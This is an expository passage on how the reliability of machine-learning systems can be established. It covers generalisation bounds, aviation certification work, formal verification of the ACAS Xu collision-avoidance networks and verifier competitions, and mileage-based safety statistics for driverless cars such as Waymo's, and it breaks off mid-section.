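A linear classifier with ten weights has a VC dimension of 10. With a million training cases, the square root in the bound is about 0.03, so the risk is at most three percentage points above the training error. This guarantee is real but weak, since testing the classifier on a million fresh cases without an error would bound its error rate at 0.0003%.

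For neural networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If d is one million and n is still one million, the square root is about 3.7. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at most 370% plus the training error. Such a bound is called vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. To bring the added term down to 0.01, the developer would need about 1.3 trillion images, which would take more than 6,600 years to film at six frames a second.

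### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether training keeps a network to a small, well-behaved subset of the functions its architecture can represent. They used the 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one, so that there was no relationship between image and label to learn, and trained standard image networks on the relabelled data.

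A network with 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce the random labels given to all 50,000 training images. It labelled 9.8% of new images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images, but labelled 86% of new ones correctly. Adding weight decay and altered copies of the images, which many researchers had credited with preventing memorisation, raised accuracy on new images only to 89%.

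A bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of training cases and the training error must give the same figure for both experiments, because all three are the same in both. The figure must be at least about 90% to be true for the random labels, which makes it useless for the true labels, where the network errs on 14% of new images.

### Two proofs about what bounds cannot do

A better bound might cover only the networks that the training algorithm reaches on realistic data. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that even such a bound can fail, and their simplest example is a linear classifier. The numbers below are illustrative.

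Suppose each case has a signal that indicates the right answer and 100,000 components of random noise, and a model is trained on 1,000 cases. The model gives each case a score, which is positive if its answer is right. The signal adds 1 to every score. The model has also memorised the noise in each training case, which adds another 2 to that case's score. Noise memorised from other cases changes every score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Training cases therefore score around 3 and new cases around 1, and the model is almost never wrong about either.

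If the noise in every training case is reversed, the memorised part counts against the right answer, the scores drop to about −1, and the model gets every case wrong. But noise is as likely to point one way as the other, so the reversed data set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. So for almost any sample, the algorithm could have produced a model with a risk close to zero and an error of 100% on that sample. A theorem that limits the gap between sample error and risk for all these models at once therefore has to allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

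The gap in this example is harmless, because the sample makes the model look worse than it is. The result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and in principle it might not apply to a one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter also found that several published bounds got worse as the networks received more training data, because the bounds depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the data.

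In 2023 Michael Gastpar and colleagues considered bounds that may use the trained network and its training data in any way. They proved that if the network can fit almost any labels, no such bound can be close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every population.

An extreme example shows the difficulty. A network has labelled all its training images correctly. In one case, it also labels every other image correctly. In another, it has memorised the training images, and the correct labels for all other images were assigned by coin flip. Someone who sees only the network and the training images cannot tell which case they are in. A valid bound must therefore allow for the 50% error in the second case, which makes it at least 50 percentage points too high in the first.

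Gastpar and colleagues then allowed the bound to depend on the algorithm as well. They found that if an algorithm learns well on some populations, no bound for it can be tight on every population. A bound can still be tight for one particular task, but it has to use some knowledge of the task or the algorithm.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Other researchers replied with bounds that are not vacuous. Most of them used PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester and others developed in the late 1990s. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over the network's weights. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, usually the trained weights with some random noise added. With probability at least 1 − δ,

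kl(sample error, risk) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from Q. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures the distance between two error rates. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. If a network still works when its weights are disturbed, Q can be spread widely, so KL(Q‖P) stays small and the bound is tighter.

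P resembles the prior distribution of a Bayesian network, but a bad choice of P only makes the bound weaker, not false.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this theory in 2017 to get the first convincing figures for networks with far more weights than training cases. They trained networks on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had about 471,000 weights and a VC dimension of roughly 26 million. They adjusted the noise in its weights to minimise the bound, which gave a KL of 5,144. The noisy network misclassified 2.8% of the training images. The right-hand side of the formula is then about 0.094, and solving for the risk gives an upper bound of 16.1%. The measured error on new images was 3.4%.

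So the guaranteed figure was nearly five times the real one, on an easy task. Still, researchers could now use the theory to distinguish learning from memorising. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a similar network on random labels, which it could only memorise, the KL rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

The bound is for the noisy network, so it gives no guarantee to a developer who deploys the original network. Choosing P using part of the data can bring the bound much closer to the measured error. The remaining data then serve much the same purpose as a test set.

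A related method compresses the network. If a trained model can be described in b bits, using a code fixed in advance, the bound adds

√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

to the sample error. With a million cases, a description of 100,000 bits adds 0.19, while a million uncompressed 16-bit weights add about 2.4. Bounds of this sort have reached large networks, but the figures are poor. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 result that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% for a network that achieved 65%.

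In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained an upper bound of about 96% on how often a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, wrongly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word). Guessing at random among some 50,000 tokens would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time, so the model has provably learned something. The same group later extended the method to models with up to 70 billion weights. These results help explain why large networks generalise at all, which was the original puzzle, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a system errs once in a hundred cases or once in a million.

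### What the runway study used instead

Balduzzi and colleagues reached much the same view. They expected VC-type bounds to be vacuous for their network and newer bounds to be far weaker than results from evaluation data. They recommended using bounds based on evaluation data for the performance figures, and complexity-based bounds to check for overfitting and needlessly complex architectures. They had time to work out only the bounds based on evaluation data.

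They assumed that the extractor's errors, measured in its own standard deviations, are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ below 5. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on n independent test images is then within

√2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

of the true average, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. With a million images and a total chance of failure of 1 in 10 million for all the quantities together, the margin is about 0.029. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges meet, the observed average error was 0.284, so the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

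This precision is hypothetical, because the million images did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues took the averages from the much smaller validation data and assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a million test images would give the same values. They estimated that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them, which is feasible for an aircraft programme.

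Even with a real test set of that size, the margin would be too narrow. If errors stay correlated for about 18 frames, a million frames are equivalent to only about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.029 to roughly 0.12. The network may also make similar mistakes on every approach to the same runway, in which case the number of different runways matters more than the number of frames. The validation data already suggested this, because errors on one runway were clearly biased, probably for lack of similar training data. Balduzzi and colleagues left that runway out of the calculation because it would have skewed the simulation of the whole system. It may be the most informative runway for a pilot about to land on an unfamiliar one.

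Another weakness is that the margin applies to averages, while a crash is more likely to come from a rare large error. If errors are normally distributed, an error more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million frames. Without that assumption, the rate could be as high as 1 in 25 for the same average and standard deviation. In Balduzzi and colleagues' plots, the errors follow the normal curve well in the middle and depart from it mainly at the extremes.

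### Representative data and the MLEAP project

All these theorems assume that the sample is a random draw from the inputs the system will receive. Balduzzi and colleagues checked how well their data covered the operating domain by dividing the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 cells. About 700 contained at least one image. Many of the empty cells were positions that are dangerous to fly in, such as a steep approach far off to one side. The images also showed too little bad weather, and no deserts or runways wider than 50 metres. The team concluded that the data were not complete enough.

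Covering the domain is also a weaker condition than representing it. A cell with one image counts as covered even if a tenth of all landings fall in it. Checking whether the proportions are right requires knowing how often each condition occurs in operation, including conditions that nobody thought to write down.

EASA commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to carry out MLEAP, a two-year project to find practical methods for problems like these. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and tests existing methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

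No single method was enough for any of the problems. Most had been designed for other purposes and gave no direct figure for completeness or representativeness, and none isolated even a few of the fifteen factors. The consortium found the methods useful for organising an assessment, but it calls the information they provide "fuzzy" and says experts must interpret it. The experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. A theorem with a precise δ therefore depends on a condition that only expert judgement can confirm at present.

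The consortium updated the first CoDANN report's overview of generalisation bounds and listed misunderstanding the bounds among the common mistakes in developing a model. It points out that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so networks that score better on them tend to do worse on new data. Yiding Jiang and colleagues had found the same in 2019, after training more than 10,000 networks. This is a problem for using complexity-based bounds to choose between architectures, because developers relying on the wrong measure would tend to pick the worse network.

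The project also dealt with robustness, meaning whether performance stays stable when inputs are noisy or corrupted. EASA also uses the word for rare combinations of conditions, outliers, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs. These cases need separate tests, because a generalisation bound, like the binomial count, limits only the average error over the population sampled.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

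EASA's approach is based on what the CoDANN reports call the W-shaped process. Aircraft software normally follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for the learned part. According to Cima and colleagues, the developer first derives requirements for the network and builds data sets to match them, then chooses error measures and architectures before training. The developer evaluates the trained network on a test set that played no part in design. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's hardware, the developer has to verify its performance again, since the conversion may have changed it. The last step is an independent check that the data were suitable and used properly.

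The agency described this process in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them under human oversight. Under one of its objectives, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. Given the figures above, the bound for a large network will in practice come from a test set. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

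The industry standard has taken longer than planned. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the name ARP6983/ED-324. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected a process standard by the end of 2022. A draft opened for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee's slides from that month give June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The standard was not published by then. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development, and the committee's own page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a separate paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

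The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also funded work on a different approach, called Overarching Properties, in which the developer argues directly that a system does what was intended and causes no unacceptable harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues try it out on a system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. Each step of the argument rests on explicit premises, which an assessor can challenge one at a time. For the Daedalean network, two of the first premises to challenge would be that its errors are normally distributed and that the runways in the data resemble the next one it is used on.

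## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

The runway study had to rely on samples, because nobody can test every possible image. For a small network, a computer can instead treat the network as a formula and prove that its output stays within set limits for every input in a region. The best-known example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

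### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, gives advice computed by an optimisation that finds the best action for each situation, allowing for uncertain sensor readings. For the unmanned version, ACAS Xu, this produces a table of over 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers, so developers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small networks do this in less than 3 megabytes. In simulations, the compressed version performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

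The advisory depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to one's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. Each combination of one of five previous advisories and one of nine time values has its own network, so each network needs only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and outputs scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

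Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write the desired behaviour as inequalities. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. The third says that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never chooses "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distance ρ in feet, direction θ and relative heading ψ in radians, and speeds in feet per second:

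if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > lowest score among the four turns

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The unit is active when z is positive and passes z on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether any input in the region produces those states and violates the property. The property is proved if no combination of states allows a violation; otherwise the algorithm returns an input that violates it.

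Take a network with one input x, two hidden units u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and output y = u + v. The claim is that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. There are four combinations to check:

| u | v | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the claim is proved for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.5, the first row would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.5.

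With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input. To look for a y of at least 0.5 with x between 0 and 1, it starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5, then raises u to 0.5 to make the sum correct. Now u doesn't match its own input, so the algorithm raises that input, and with it x, to 0.5. The input to v becomes −0.5, for which v's output of 0 is already correct. The search has found x = 0.5 without considering any combination of states.

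Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a unit only after it has repaired that unit five times. It also tracks the range of each unit. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the input to v is never positive, so v is always inactive and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

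No shortcut of this kind can work on every network unless many other problems believed to be hard are also easy. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and n clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all the clauses.

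Write "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so that the opposite of x is 1 − x. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can reach n. Since a network's inputs may also be fractions, the encoding has to exclude them. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero does so, because between 0 and 1 this expression is zero only at the two ends. (The expression that Katz and colleagues use for this step also lets x = 0.5 through, but the substitution repairs the proof.)

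A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Computer scientists have looked for an algorithm that can do this for half a century, and most believe that none exists. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Problems that are at least as hard as 3-SAT, but whose solutions are easy to check, are called NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

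### Results for the ten properties

| | Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
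| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
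| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder, different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The times are totals over the networks and leave out the runs that timed out. Altogether they come to about ten days.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real defect. The network's outputs differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the property, and the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

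### What a proof covers and what it leaves out

Before this work, certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the binomial calculation would only put an upper bound of about 2 in a million on the average failure rate for encounters like the simulated ones. Suppose a network fails in a region that covers 1% of the range of each of its five inputs. That region contains one ten-billionth of all possible inputs, so 1.5 million random inputs would have a 0.015% chance of hitting it. A completed search either finds such a region or proves that none exists.

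A proof also holds however often each input occurs, so unlike the statistical guarantees in the earlier sections, it remains valid under any distribution shift within the region. Like a test result, the proof applies to one fixed set of weights, but after retraining the developer can run the search again without collecting new data.

Even so, property 3 guarantees less than it seems to. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a strong turn begun at that distance moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways before they meet. The proof rules out "clear of conflict" in the last second, when it hardly matters, and leaves open whether a warning came in time. The property also doesn't require the turn to be in a sensible direction. Checking a rule base against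 itself has the same weakness, because both methods assume that what people wrote down is correct.

The inputs may also be wrong. If a sensor reports an intruder at twice its true distance, the network can satisfy every property and still give bad advice.

A proof about single pieces of advice also doesn't cover a whole encounter. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy property 3 at every step while the aircraft flew almost straight on. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, an engineer has to add a model of how they move and respond to advice, and trace the effects over time. Katz and colleagues leave this to future work. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on ARCH-COMP, a competition with a category for these closed-loop problems, in which the network's output affects its later inputs.

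### Rounding errors

The mathematics of Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic. Exact fractions would have made the search at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and restarted parts of the calculation when the accumulated error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

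Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem can occur in practice. For an already trained network, they found inputs that contradicted the robustness results of a complete verifier, one that always reaches a yes or no given enough time. They also constructed networks for which another type of verifier gave wrong results.

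Even if a verifier's arithmetic were perfect, a property it proved could fail in the aircraft, because the network there rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should prove properties of the deployed network instead of the full-precision model. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce different scores. A developer can allow for this by proving each property with a margin, but needs a reliable limit on the rounding error of the actual hardware.

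### Speed and scale in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

Most of the leading tools work with bounds. In the two-unit example, u and v each lie between 0 and 1, which gives a crude upper limit of 2 for the output. Straight lines give a tighter limit. For x between −1 and 1, u is at most (x + 1)/2 and v is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to exactly 1, which proves the claim without any splitting. If the lines are too loose, the tool splits the region or a unit and tries again. Graphics processors can handle thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

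Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. One of the tools, PyRAT, took one to three seconds per network to check property 1. In 2017, Reluplex had taken 2.7 hours on average and failed on four networks.

Tools can verify larger networks if the property is narrow enough. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the image changes in these problems range from altering a single pixel to altering every pixel slightly. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN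 could prove only 123 of 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved. The benchmark is a poor test of whether ACT's 77 additional proofs are correct, because its designers had removed the cases where they could find a counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner had one such case, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955. Agate's total was partly due to a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none.

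Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the judges applied the input limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

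### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer could write down property 3 because "straight ahead" is a range of angles. For a camera image, the inputs are pixel brightness values, and nobody knows a set of inequalities that holds for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a set could be used to detect pedestrians without the network.

Verification of image networks therefore mostly concerns local robustness. The engineer takes one image x₀ and a small number δ and tries to prove that

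if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then the network gives x and x₀ the same label

This rules out adversarial examples within δ of that image, but it doesn't establish that the label is right. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a robustness proof shows that it will keep making the mistake when the pixels change slightly. The competition's object-detection problems are similar, since the verifier checks whether at least one detection of the same object survives the changes.

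The regions are also tiny. A pedestrian taking one step changes many pixels by far more than a typical δ. One set of problems in VNN-COMP covers movements of an indoor camera, which are closer to what a robot encounters, but its examples are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. These percentages come from 10,000 test images, so to say how often the network will be provably robust in use, a developer has to go back to the binomial count, which assumes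 a random sample.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the images. In one benchmark, this generator receives the distance to a car and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and the network under test has to estimate the distance from the resulting image. The requirement that the estimate be close to the true distance can then be written as a formula. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that they resemble real camera images. Even in this simplified setting, the best tools found counterexamples to 12 of the 21 properties.

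### Guarantees based on a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems in general. Their proposal combines a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Where certainty is impossible, the proof could give an upper limit on the probability of harm. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and should then meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to supply the guarantee for systems above a certain level of risk.

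Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols and that the physical world is too complex to describe in enough detail for strong guarantees about most serious threats. The specification is also hard to write, since "harms nobody" is even harder to turn into a formula than "contains a pedestrian".

A quantitative guarantee can also be much weaker than its headline figure. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system running a chemical plant will cause a leak in fewer than one in a billion hours, provided the world model is right. If something outside the model happens in one hour out of 10,000, the proof doesn't cover that hour. The guaranteed limit on hours with a leak is then about one in 10,000, and a better proof using the same model would not lower it.

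Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that might. They add that outsiders can check a written model for omissions, whereas nobody can inspect the assumptions hidden in a network's weights, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller when observations contradict the model. These arguments are convincing for a chemical plant or an aircraft, where engineers already have good models and a safe state to fall back on. They are much weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of how those people will respond.

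## Driverless cars: how many miles are enough

The developers of a driverless car cannot prove that it will brake for every pedestrian, but they can drive it and count its crashes. A crash count measures the harm directly and works for any kind of software. But serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. The aviation limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

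If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion has to continue until this chance, at λ = 10⁻⁹, has fallen to 5%:

t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

This is the rule of three with hours in place of test cases. Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, so a thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. A single failure would make the test longer.

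Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability required of a flight-control system, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

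The other shortcut is redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't easily rule out such joint failures in more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

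### From flight hours to road miles

Human drivers set a less demanding standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, gives the American rate in 2013 as 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is roughly 270 times the hourly limit for aviation. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they meet this standard and two others.

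| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

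A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

The last row comes from the formula

n = λ₁ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Without the second number the answer is 5 billion miles, but then a car that really is 20% safer would fail the test half the time. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles. Large ones are much cheaper. By an exact count, a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of passing after about 580 million miles.

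These figures assume that the failure rate is constant, that the software doesn't change, and that the test roads represent the roads where people will use the car. They also assume that failures are independent, although a fault in shared software can affect a whole fleet on the same day. Kalra and Paddock call their results optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and cars have continued to improve.

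### What Waymo's record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that succeeded Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its own crash counts come from reports it must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and the human crash rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. Both figures exclude freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive. A crash counts if it injures anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.

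| Crashes | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| With any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals here are exact Poisson limits that treat the human rate as known, so they account only for random variation in Waymo's crashes.

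The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these make up almost half of all its injury crashes. They include cases in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, which better software can only partly prevent. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

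Earlier studies found reductions of a similar size. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Waymo's researchers wrote these papers, but the crash reports and mileage data are public, so others can repeat the calculations.

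Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't publish them as a separate category. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, 271.3 million miles would give a 95% upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Deaths probably fall when serious crashes fall by 95%, but the crash count alone doesn't establish by how much, because the few serious crashes that remain could be unusually deadly.

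Waymo has also tested its software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but human drivers had caused these crashes, so the reconstructions provide little evidence about any new kind of fatal mistake that only a computer would make.

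### Is the human benchmark fair?

When Waymo's cars had driven 170 million miles, the journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered the company's data incomplete. There are also several reasons to question the data on human drivers used for comparison.

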